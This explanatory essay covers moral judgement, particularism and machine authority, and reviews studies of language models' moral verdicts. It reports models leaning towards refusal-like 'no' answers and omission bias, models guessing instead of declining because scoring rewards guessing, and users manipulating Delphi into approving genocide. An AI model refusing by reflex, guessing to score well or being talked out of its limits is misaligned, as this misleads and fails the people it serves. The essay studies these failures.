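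Training a model to reason may even make it less likely to decline questions it can't answer. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Polina Kirichenko and colleagues gave 20 models questions that they should have declined, including some that lacked essential details. Models with extra training in reasoning were 24% worse at declining on average. One likely cause is the way developers score answers. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I need to know more" always scores zero. Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common tests reward guessing in this way.

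Models can also lack important facts because users leave them out. For *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what they would do. Given the full descriptions directly, the language models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Users often left out important symptoms, but the models also gave some misleading answers, and users sometimes ignored good ones.

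Developers can train models to do better. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Tao Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE, a system Google built to interview patients, with 20 primary care doctors. Actors played the patients in 159 cases and answered questions by text. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. It did about equally well when it worked from the doctors' conversations instead of its own, which suggests that it gathered information about as well as they did and was better at interpreting it. However, the doctors weren't used to text consultations, and the actors had no reason to hide anything.

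The models in these studies date from early 2025 or before, so their scores may understate what late-2026 models can do. Better questioning would help most with facts that doctors already recognise as important, such as whether a patient takes blood thinners. It would help less with the drowsy, pale patient in the English Midlands, whose early warning score was normal. A model could ask whether a patient looks unwell, but it would need a reason to ask about that patient and someone at the bedside who could tell.

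## Moral judgement without rules

A doctor and a family can agree on every fact about a dying patient and still disagree about whether to keep treating him. They disagree about what is right, so more information wouldn't settle it. Some philosophers think moral judgement is the clearest example of judgement that rules can't capture. It is also harder to check, because doctors can usually test a medical judgement by seeing how the patient does, but that wouldn't show whether the doctor or the family was right.

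### Whether virtue can be written down

Aristotle held that generalisations in ethics are true only "for the most part" and that judging a particular case depends on perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests he might be called the forefather of particularism, the view that good moral judgement doesn't depend on principles.

John McDowell developed Aristotle's idea in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He thought a kind person is reliably sensitive to what a situation calls for. Anyone who tries to turn that sensitivity into rules will eventually meet a case where following them is plainly wrong. The rule "Visit your friends when they are in hospital" fails for a friend who wants to be alone, and adding an exception for friends who ask to be alone fails for one who asks only out of politeness. McDowell wrote that people know what to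 do "not by applying universal principles but by being a certain kind of person" (quoted in Donnan, *Moral Particularism*, 2008).

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that moral principles are "at best crutches" and may lead people into error. He thinks moral questions have right answers, so he isn't a relativist. His main argument rests on the claim, quoted in PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*, that a fact can be a reason for an act in one case and irrelevant, or even a reason against it, in another.

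### A reason that changes sides

Suppose a dinner guest is about to tell a funny story. If the story is harmless, the fact that people will enjoy it is a reason to tell it. If it humiliates someone at the table, their enjoyment makes it worse. Put invented numbers on how good it is to tell the story: 0 if it is harmless and nobody laughs, 2 if it is harmless and people enjoy it, −3 if it humiliates someone and nobody laughs, and −6 if it humiliates someone and people enjoy it. Write e = 1 for enjoyment, h = 1 for humiliation, and 0 otherwise. Then

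$$\text{value} = 2e - 3h - 5eh$$

Enjoyment adds 2 in one case and subtracts 3 in the other, just as a quiet patient was good or bad news to the nurse depending on the patient's breathing.

One reply from generalists, who think moral judgement needs principles, is that the formula is itself a principle. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argued in 2005 that a principle can describe when a reason counts for an act and when it counts against it, so Dancy's claim about reasons doesn't rule out principles. Cecchini, in *Problems for hard moral particularism*, also finds the argument from changing reasons unconvincing.

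The other reply is that the example describes the features badly. Replace "enjoyment" with "innocent enjoyment" (i) and "enjoyment of someone's humiliation" (m), and the same numbers fit

$$\text{value} = 2i - 3h - 3m$$

Each feature now always counts the same way. Goldberg did something similar when he rescaled the loan officers' financial ratios, after which a sum fitted better.

A particularist can answer that the exceptions never run out. The humiliated guest may have agreed to be the target, or may be a bully whom the others have feared for years. The disagreement is then about whether the list of exceptions ends, or at least stays short enough for a person to use.

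Generalists also ask how anyone could learn morality without principles. In 2000, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued that people who learn the word "wrong" from examples must pick up some pattern, since otherwise they couldn't apply it to new cases. That seems right, but a pattern can be learnable and still too complicated to state, like the one handwritten sevens share. Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how people learn right from wrong without moral rules.

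### Networks trained on moral cases

The philosopher Paul Churchland had already proposed something like this. A trained network represents each case as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space, and cases it treats alike lie close together. Churchland thought of moral knowledge as a set of prototypes, typical examples around which other cases cluster. In his account, people who disagree about early abortion may know the same facts but match the fetus to different prototypes, one side to a tiny person and the other to a growth.

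Andy Clark, another philosopher sympathetic to neural networks, agreed that moral knowledge goes beyond any list of rules, but thought Churchland had underrated language. In a 1996 essay he argued that people use moral principles to direct one another's attention and work out solutions together. A principle can therefore be useful in an argument even if it doesn't describe how anyone recognises a wrong.

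Marcello Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion with a small network, which he analysed in detail in 2013. The network processed each case one phrase at a time, using 24 units to represent the case and another 24 to store information about the earlier phrases. In every case, Jack or Jill killed the other or allowed the other to die. There were six possible motives and eight possible consequences. Guarini gave the network no moral rules, but trained it on 59 cases labelled permissible or impermissible and tested it on 267 others.

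Some of the cases imitated an argument by Judith Jarvis Thomson. In it, you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. Thomson thinks you may disconnect yourself, and that abortion after rape is similar enough to be permissible too. Guarini labelled the training cases so that letting someone die to escape a burden imposed by others was permissible, but killing for the same purpose was not. The training set had only four cases of each kind, yet the network's answers fit this pattern in all 33 new cases of each kind.

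Guarini then looked at how the network represented the cases. Killing and revenge moved a case's representation towards the impermissible side along the direction of greatest variation, while self-defence and relieving extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible side. When he entered just "Jill kills Jack", which was not in the training set, the network classified it as impermissible. When he replaced "kills" with a meaningless input and added freedom from an imposed burden, the network classified the result as permissible. He concluded that each feature always pushes in the same direction, though by varying amounts, and he calls such a tendency a contributory standard. If he is right, the network had learned something like principles without anyone stating them.

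The network also had a kind of internal conflict about one killing to escape a burden. Guarini measured how far the case lay from each group of cases by the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

where x is the case, μ is the centre of the group, and Σ describes how widely the group spreads in each direction. In one dimension, this is the ordinary distance divided by the group's standard deviation. A point that is 4 units from the centres of two groups, with standard deviations of 4 and 1, is therefore at a distance of 1 from one and 4 from the other, and so belongs with the more spread-out group. By this measure the killing lay closer to the permissible cases, although the network's answer was "impermissible". Guarini thinks people may feel a similar pull when Thomson's comparison makes them reconsider a verdict.

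The experiment is weak evidence against particularism. People chose the features and labelled the cases, and if they weighed each feature consistently, the network would learn to do the same. The constant directions may therefore come from the training cases rather than from anything about morality. Guarini's analysis also counts mainly against the extreme view that features have no direction of their own. On Dancy's more moderate view, a feature can have a default direction that other features can reverse.

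Guarini also argues against the moderate view without relying on a network. A large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and the others will die unless he moves. In one version they must kill him, in another they must wound him badly, and in a third they need only ask him to push harder. Killing him seems morally closer to wounding him than to asking him to push. That would be hard to explain if saving lives cancelled the reason against killing. More plausibly, that reason still counts but the lives saved outweigh it. This is a good argument against cancelling, but it doesn't rule out reasons that count for an act in one case and against it in another.

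This dispute matters less for machines than it first seems. Guarini agrees with Dancy that a network can learn to classify moral cases without stated rules, but disagrees about how to describe what it has learned.

### Intuition first, reasons afterwards

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt reached a view close to the particularists' by studying how people judge. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) proposed the social intuitionist model, in which a person hears about an act and has a quick feeling that it is wrong. The feeling produces the verdict, and the person then looks for reasons to support it. Those reasons can change other people's minds, mainly by giving them new intuitions. Haidt allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a verdict on their own, but thought this was rare.

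His best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding, in which people hold firmly to a moral verdict they can't give a reason for. In one story, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, have sex once while travelling. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people call this wrong, citing birth defects or emotional harm. When the interviewer reminds them that the story excludes both, many admit they can't explain their verdict but keep it anyway. Haidt and his colleagues interviewed only about 30 students for the original study and never published it in a journal.

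Critics say these people did have reasons. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson pointed out in 2012 that the siblings took a serious risk, and a reckless act doesn't become right because it turns out well. In 2015, Edward Royzman and colleagues asked people whether they believed the story's assurances that the siblings would come to no harm, and many didn't. Those people had a good reason for their judgement, which the interviewer was telling them to ignore. Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that people who agree with a reason suggested by a researcher often fail to mention it themselves or to apply it in other cases.

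The critics have shown that dumbfounding is less common than Haidt claimed, but not that people's reasons cause their verdicts, which is the problem Nisbett and Wilson raised about judgements in general. Either way, researchers can predict fairly well which stories people will condemn, so the intuitions follow a pattern. A machine could learn that pattern from people's verdicts even if their explanations are wrong.

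### How models' verdicts compare with people's

Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues released in 2021, was an early large-scale attempt to train a language model to make moral judgements, using 1.7 million judgements of short descriptions. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong, so it didn't treat "to save your child" as an excuse for every act. But members of the public soon got it to classify genocide as acceptable "if it makes everybody happy". It had apparently learned that making people happy counts in favour of an act without learning when it doesn't, as in the dinner example.

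More recent models rank acts much as people do, but often differ on how good or bad the acts are. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which 940 people and two OpenAI models, the newer of them GPT-4o, rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's average ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good acts as better and bad acts as worse than people did. Such exaggeration need not lower the correlation. If people rate three acts 4, 5 and 6 and a model rates them 2, 5 and 8, the correlation is still a perfect 1.

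Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested for omission bias, the tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would lead to a better result. They compared language models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, then with two further groups of 474 and 491 people. The models showed more omission bias than people did in dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was phrased the opposite way.

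404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports some of the figures for the four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. When asked about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant acting. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. Rewording a question so that "yes" became "no" shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

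Omission bias isn't obviously a mistake. Many philosophers think killing is worse than letting die, and Guarini's training labels reflected that view. But no moral theory makes an act wrong because someone asked "Should I stay?" instead of "Should I leave?" Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that these biases probably come from the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. If so, much of the difference between the models and people comes from developers' later efforts to make the models behave well, rather than from learning to predict human writing.

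In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. The first question is whether to have the friend do it. The second is whether to stop him when he is about to do it. The consistent answers are yes and then no, to end the deer's suffering, or no and then yes, to leave the deer alone. This table gives the results for six of the models.

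| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12 billion weights) | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Answering at random would favour the same outcome in both versions half the time, so three of these models did about as well as chance. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. The test was deliberately hard, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which a language model gave conflicting answers when it answered as followers of five moral theories. On average, the models said "no" to both versions in about 30% of these dilemmas, compared with 12% of those left out. All of these models are small or old by late-2026 standards.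 Doing nothing always meant answering "no", so the test can't separate omission bias from the tendency to say "no" that Cheung and colleagues found.

Asking a model to state a moral principle in one sentence before answering made it more consistent on average. Asking it to give a tentative answer and then argue against it made "no" to both versions more common. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already answered may use its reasoning to defend that answer, which is what Haidt thinks people do. Stating a principle seems to help even if no principle fits every case, which gives some support to generalists. But some of the improvement is misleading, because "yes" to both versions became more common too.

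Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral views don't hold.

People nevertheless think highly of models' moral advice. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues had Americans rate his advice and GPT-4o's. The participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and Appiah's and GPT-4o's advice didn't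 differ significantly on nuance.

Some of those columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this problem in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* by using 20 dilemmas that appeared after GPT-4's release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. This was sensible because *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that writing style explained a model's success in an earlier comparison with students.

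The raters were 100 members of the public, 69 business students and an expert panel of academics and clergy. When they scored single pieces of advice without knowing the source, GPT-4 and Appiah did about equally well. In side-by-side comparisons, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so their true rate of preference could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 75%.

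In a second experiment with 642 people, 72.6% said beforehand that they would rather have advice from a human expert than from an AI. When people read both pieces of advice, 53.2% preferred the human's if the sources were labelled, and 46.3% did if they were not. These studies show that people find the AI's advice useful, not that it is right. A model could also write excellent replies to a columnist's readers and still reverse its verdict when someone rewords the question.

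### Whose verdicts a model should match

Whether a model should match people's verdicts depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether they can be true. If some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them, then whole societies can be mistaken, as those that accepted slavery were, and a model that matched their verdicts perfectly would be just as mistaken. Averaging many people's answers wouldn't help much, because it cancels errors that vary from person to person, like the inconsistency of Goldberg's psychologists, but keeps the errors people share.

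In medicine, a blood test or a patient's survival can expose a shared error, but the only check on a moral verdict is other moral judgements, including judgements about general principles. People have often corrected their moral views after noticing that they treated two similar cases differently. A model might help by pointing out such conflicts, like the one between the answer and the internal representation in Guarini's network, but someone would still have to decide which verdict to give up.

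If morality instead depends on people's attitudes, the developer has to decide whose attitudes count. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which language models overestimated the moral concerns of Western countries and tended to underestimate those of others. Better data might fix that, but the developer would still have to decide what to do when people disagree. If 60% of people think an act is fine and 40% think it is seriously wrong, a rating of "slightly acceptable" matches almost nobody's view. If the model is designed to match the views of whoever is asking, its answers can't correct that person when they are wrong.

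Many philosophers who base morality on attitudes mean the attitudes people would have if they were well informed and consistent. On that view too, people's current verdicts are evidence about what is right but don't settle it. Matching those verdicts would be enough only if right and wrong were whatever a particular group now thinks. Copying moral experts instead of the public raises a similar difficulty. *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that proposals to improve people's morals with AI assume that moral expertise exists and that machines can have it.

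### Predicting a verdict and making one

An anthropologist might learn to predict exactly which acts a village will condemn without condemning any of them herself. She would have captured the villagers' judgement behaviourally, but she wouldn't be making moral judgements of her own. Many philosophers think that someone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have at least some motivation not to do it. Immanuel Kant distinguished between a shopkeeper who is honest because it is right and one who is honest because it is good for business, although both give customers the correct change.

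McDowell's view leads to the same objection. He replaces rules with a trained sensitivity that belongs to a certain kind of person, who cares about others and therefore notices that a friend is upset. Although replacing rules with trained sensitivity seems to favour neural networks, a network wouldn't be kind just because it always gave the kind person's verdict. Some philosophers go further and argue that machines can't act for moral reasons at all. Haidt's findings don't remove this difference between people and machines, since people who couldn't explain what was wrong with Julie and Mark's choice still objected to it.

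Part of caring about a reason does show up in behaviour, though. Someone who cares about the deer's suffering will want the same outcome whether she has to tell her friend to go ahead or just let him. Her verdict should change with the suffering, but not with the wording alone. Lee and colleagues tested models for this, as did Oh and Demberg, and the models often failed. A model that passed might still not care, because the anthropologist would also pass without caring. But for someone who wants advice about a dying parent, an adviser that reliably responds to the right features is worth having even if it doesn't care about them.

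### Rules and judgement in Claude's constitution

Developers of language models face a practical version of the dispute between particularists and generalists. They can train a model to follow fixed rules or to judge each case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) that "we generally favor cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules". It argues that rules can fail when a model follows them rigidly where they don't serve their purpose, while judgement can adapt to new situations. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* states the company's aim for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent".

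This is close to Aristotle's view, as an article in Lawfare points out, but it isn't particularism. Anthropic accepts that relying on judgement makes a model somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate. It thinks firm rules make most sense when mistakes would be very serious, when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage people to manipulate it. The constitution therefore includes some hard constraints. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* notes that the constitution also ranks priorities. Where it doesn't give clear-cut rules, it uses broad principles.

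Anthropic's reasons for using rules hold even if the rules are sometimes wrong. A rule against helping anyone build a biological weapon could give the wrong answer in some strange case. The company can still prefer the rule, because someone with a clever story might talk a model into helping if it weighed each request on its merits.

A language model learns to obey a hard constraint in training, much as it learns everything else, whereas a computer carries out each line of an ordinary program exactly. The model also has to recognise when a request falls under the constraint, so applying even a firm rule depends on trained judgement. The advantage of a firm rule is that testers know what counts as breaking it. To test a model's judgement about a dying patient's treatment, they need to compare it with people's verdicts, and the doctor and the family may disagree.

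## When a good judge may be given authority

Even if tests showed that a model judged dying patients' treatment as well as an experienced doctor, it wouldn't follow that the model should be allowed to decide. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) distinguishes the ability to make decisions from the power to make them. Many people have the ability to make an American president's decisions, but an election gives only one of them the power.

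We also can't safely infer that a machine shouldn't decide just because it doesn't judge as people do. Hospitals send emergency teams in response to early warning scores, which work nothing like a nurse's judgement. Moor thinks what matters is whether the basis for a computer's decisions reliably produces good ones. In Moor's view, it seldom helps to ask whether a person decides on the same basis, because the answer depends on how we describe the basis. Arthur Samuel's checkers program looked a few moves ahead, as people do, but it rated each position with a weighted sum, which people generally don't use.

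### Reliance, trust and discretion

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform well. Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting someone also means depending on her good will, not just on her habits or fears. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. Reliance can also outlast trust. Shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food at the local shop may still have to buy food there and count on security guards to frighten the poisoner off.

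Hatherley (2020) concludes in *Limits of trust in medical AI* that if trust requires good will, a hospital can rely on a model but can't trust it. Mainz replies that medical AI can be trustworthy on at least one philosophical account of trust. *Intentional machines* also defends trust in medical AI.

Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, explains trust in medical AI as giving it discretion, the authority to answer a question that no rule settles in advance. For example, a doctor deciding whether a frail patient should have a certain treatment used to judge from a few facts in the record and what she saw at the bedside. Now she relies largely on a colour-coded risk score, so she has given the software part of her discretion. Nickel counts this as trust if she does it because she expects the software to perform well and thinks it ought to, given its purpose, but not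 if she uses it only because she has no better option.

The software can't owe the doctor anything, so Nickel places the obligation on the people who designed and deployed it. She has probably never met them, but people also trust couriers they don't know. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues had offered a less demanding account, in which a doctor trusts software when she relies on it without monitoring it. Nickel objects that she would then have only herself to blame if the software failed. On his account, she has a complaint against the people who invited her to depend on it.

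It matters little whether we call this trust in the software or trust in its makers. In either case, a grant of discretion needs a person or organisation that will answer for it. Nickel suggests that a doctor check four things before making one:

1. Which question will the software answer? "Which treatment is most likely to keep this patient from coming back to hospital?" is a much narrower question than "What should we do for this patient?"
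2. Are there good reasons to let it answer? It may make fewer mistakes than she does, or it may make decisions more consistent across a ward.
3. Does she know those reasons? If managers secretly use the same software to rank doctors, her trust is unsound.
4. Does the grant have proper limits? Doctors may defer to software even when their own judgement should warn them, or lose skills that they no longer practise.

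Limits on authority matter even when the person who holds it means well. Baier gives the example of a babysitter who starts painting the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better, although nobody entrusted her with decorating it.

### Raz's conditions for legitimate authority

Nickel asks for good reasons to hand over a decision, but doesn't give a general test of when they are good enough. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed one. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, quotes his remark that authority "removes the decision from one person to another". Raz asked what could justify that. His answer, which he revised in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), is called the service conception, because an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people under it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

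- The normal justification thesis requires that people conform better to the reasons they already have if they set out to follow the authority than if they don't.
- The independence condition requires that, on the matter in question, conforming to those reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.
- The dependence thesis requires the authority to base its orders on its own attempt to weigh those same reasons.

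Suppose a nurse makes the right call in 80 cases out of 100 on her own and in 88 if she follows a model, while a more experienced colleague gets 92 right without it. If all mistakes are equally bad, the model meets the condition set by the normal justification thesis for the first nurse but not for the second. The same model can therefore have a claim to authority over some of the staff and not others.

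Mistakes are rarely equally bad, though. A doctor who followed Alur and colleagues' most accurate rule for patients who were bleeding would have been right more often, but she would have sent home too many people in danger.

Raz also says that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, through as much inquiry as the matter's importance calls for. If nobody has compared a model with the nurse, she would be gambling by following it, even if it is better than she is. A hospital needs this requirement because it has no other way to tell good models from bad ones, even if, as Kirby argues, other parts of Raz's work imply that subjects needn't believe an authority is legitimate.

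The dependence thesis rules out giving authority to some accurate models. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much patients would cost, and less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The program predicted costs well, but doctors' reason for offering extra care was illness. A strict reader of Raz might object that no machine "attempts" to weigh reasons. The developers would then have to make the attempt when they choose what the machine predicts.

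The independence condition protects decisions that people should make themselves, even if they make them badly. A model might predict better than a young woman which career would satisfy her. But for Raz, people partly create their own lives through such choices, and she would lose that by taking orders. Much medical treatment involves both decisions of this kind and decisions that could be handed over. A machine might meet Raz's conditions for setting the dose of a cancer drug but not for deciding whether the patient should accept the side effects for a few more months of life.

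Raz thinks a legitimate order replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons, rather than being one more reason to weigh. This would help the radiologists who counted the same evidence twice when they combined an AI's estimate with their own. A radiologist who uses the AI's estimate in place of her own reading can't make that mistake. She can still use the patient's history if the AI hasn't seen it, because that lies outside the question she handed over.

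Critics say Raz's service conception makes authority too easy to get. Stephen Darwall points out that someone might manage his money better by following a financial expert, but the expert has no right to his obedience. Others object that Raz overlooks a special bond between rulers and the people they rule. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (Rondel, 2012) argues that the theory can't explain the authority of democratic decisions. Darwall's point seems right for machines. A model that meets Raz's conditions gives a doctor good reason to follow it, but it has no right to be obeyed. If her hospital orders her to follow it, the duty comes from the hospital, which has to justify the order.

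### Keeping the signature and losing the decision

Letting a machine recommend and a person approve may not avoid these problems, because the person may approve whatever the machine recommends. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders formally control a company's board, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

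Real authority depends on information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. If the boss finds out, she chooses the one she prefers. If only the subordinate finds out, her best option is to approve his proposal, because she could easily pick something worse if she chose blindly.

Let E be the probability that the boss learns enough to choose for herself, and e the probability that the subordinate does. Her preferred project is worth B to her, and his is worth αB on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. Leaving out the cost of her time, she can expect

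$$EB + (1-E)\,e\alpha B$$

if she keeps the right to decide, and

$$e\alpha B + (1-e)\,EB$$

if she gives it to him. The difference between them is

$$eE(1-\alpha)B$$

so for given values of E and e, the right to decide is worth something only in cases where both of them are informed and they disagree.

Suppose the subordinate is now software that has a useful recommendation in 90 of 100 cases, the consultant has time to examine 20 properly, and α is 0.9. Her judgement settles 20 cases and the software's recommendation settles 72, although she signs all of them. In the remaining eight, she hasn't examined the case and the software has no useful recommendation. If B is 1, her right to overrule the software is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.018 per case. If she could examine every case, it would be worth 0.09, five times as much.

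She also has less reason to investigate as the software improves. In the model, the benefit of raising E slightly is proportional to 1 − eα, which is 0.19 with the numbers above and falls to 0.05 if the software improves until eα is 0.95. People outside the hospital may be most reassured that a doctor approves everything just when she has less reason to check. Aghion and Tirole find that overwork and urgent decisions also shift real authority to subordinates.

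Their main argument for delegating formal authority applies poorly to machines. A human subordinate works harder to find good projects if the boss can't overrule him, but software doesn't reduce its effort when a doctor rejects its advice. Software also doesn't seek perks or promotion, so if α is below 1, its developers probably trained it towards a goal that differs from the hospital's.

Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement in which the subordinate acts without asking and the boss can reverse the action afterwards, but does so only if the harm from leaving it in place outweighs the trouble of reversing it. This could work for moving a patient to a ward with closer monitoring, which staff can undo within the hour, but not for an amputation, which can't be undone.

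### Weizenbaum's objection and Moor's reply

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought people should keep making some decisions themselves, however accurate computers became. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automatic therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he accepted that computers might sometimes reach correct legal or psychiatric decisions, but only on a basis that he said no human being should accept. He also opposed using them to replace people in roles that call for respect, understanding and love.

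Moor thinks competence can be tested empirically. When the standards are clear, as in picking winning horses, a record of results is enough, and a bettor who usually wins needn't explain how. When the standards are fuzzy, as in grading essays, people can't agree on which decisions were right, so the reasons matter more. Moor's example of a program that could give reasons was MYCIN, which had over 200 rules for choosing antibiotics. Doctors could ask it to show how it had reached a conclusion, and in a preliminary evaluation experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

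Moor seems right about antibiotics, since a patient with a blood infection mainly wants the drug that works. Weizenbaum's objection is stronger where the human relationship is part of what people need. Someone in therapy may want another person to understand her, and a machine's record of successful treatment wouldn't show that it understood her. But this supports keeping human therapists only if they try to understand their patients. An exhausted official who spends two minutes on an asylum claim doesn't offer the applicant much respect or understanding either.

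Empirical tests also have limits. Nobody can run a realistic trial of a system that would launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, because a failure would be intolerable and real warnings are too rare. If authority depends on demonstrated competence, no machine can qualify for this role, however good it is. The fact that people haven't demonstrated competence at it either is hardly a reason to add a decision-maker whose failures are less familiar.

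Moor concluded that computers should never choose human values and goals, according to *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, a later paper on his article. The later paper objects that values are too intertwined with computer decision making for people to separate the two. Even choosing a threshold for the bleeding score means deciding how many extra admissions are worth making to avoid missing someone in danger. In a trained model, that decision may be hidden in how the developers penalised each kind of error. A hospital that wants to follow Moor has to find these choices and make them itself.

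### Deciding for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections to weapons that choose their own targets. The first is that nobody can write moral judgement down as rules, so machines can't exercise it. This objection is weak against networks that learn from examples. The second is that a machine couldn't act for the right reasons, even if it never made a mistake.

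"Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" describes a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill people he hates. He attacks only legitimate targets, so he does nothing that a good soldier wouldn't do, yet many people would object to sending him. The paper also describes a sociopath who follows the laws of war but is not moved by moral reasons. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because it has no view about why killing is serious.

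The obvious reply is that people in authority have mixed motives too. A surgeon may operate for the money, and a judge may give a fair sentence because she wants a promotion, yet we still accept their authority. Purves and colleagues answer that accepting a few sociopaths because recruiters can't detect them all is different from adopting a policy of deploying them. That distinction is fair, but they regard their objection as one strong reason among others, which could be outweighed if the weapons behaved much better than soldiers. The objection therefore raises the standard a machine must meet but doesn't rule machines out.

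The objection also gets weaker when a person with good reasons makes the important choice. An insulin pump has no reasons, but the doctor who prescribes it does, and her reasons cover everything the pump is likely to do. But a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon may have good reasons for the mission and no reason to kill the particular man it selects.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made a related distinction between reckoning and judgement. Reckoning was his word for the calculation and prediction that current AI systems do, and may do extremely well. Judgement, as he used the word, also requires ethical commitment and responsibility to the world itself. Someone with judgement cares whether a patient is really ill, not just whether the medical record lists an illness. Smith worried that people would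 use reckoning where judgement is needed, and would come to expect no more than reckoning from one another.

As with moral advice, testers can detect part of this difference from a model's behaviour, for instance by giving it an impossible blood result and checking whether it recommends a new test. Smith's argument is most persuasive for situations nobody thought to test, where a person who cares about the outcome may notice that something is badly wrong. The argument also counts against officials who process cases mechanically, and Smith would presumably have criticised them too.

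### The responsibility gap

The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* argues that computers' decisions would differ in nature from people's even if they were no worse. A person can say she was wronged by a moral agent who harmed her, but not by a computer or a falling rock.

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. People normally blame a machine's maker or operator, who could have controlled or foreseen what it did. Matthias argued that if the machine learned its behaviour from data, nobody may have had enough control to deserve the blame. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied this to an autonomous weapon that kills people who have surrendered. The programmers couldn't have predicted it, the commander didn't choose it, and punishing the weapon makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use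 such weapons, since a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death.

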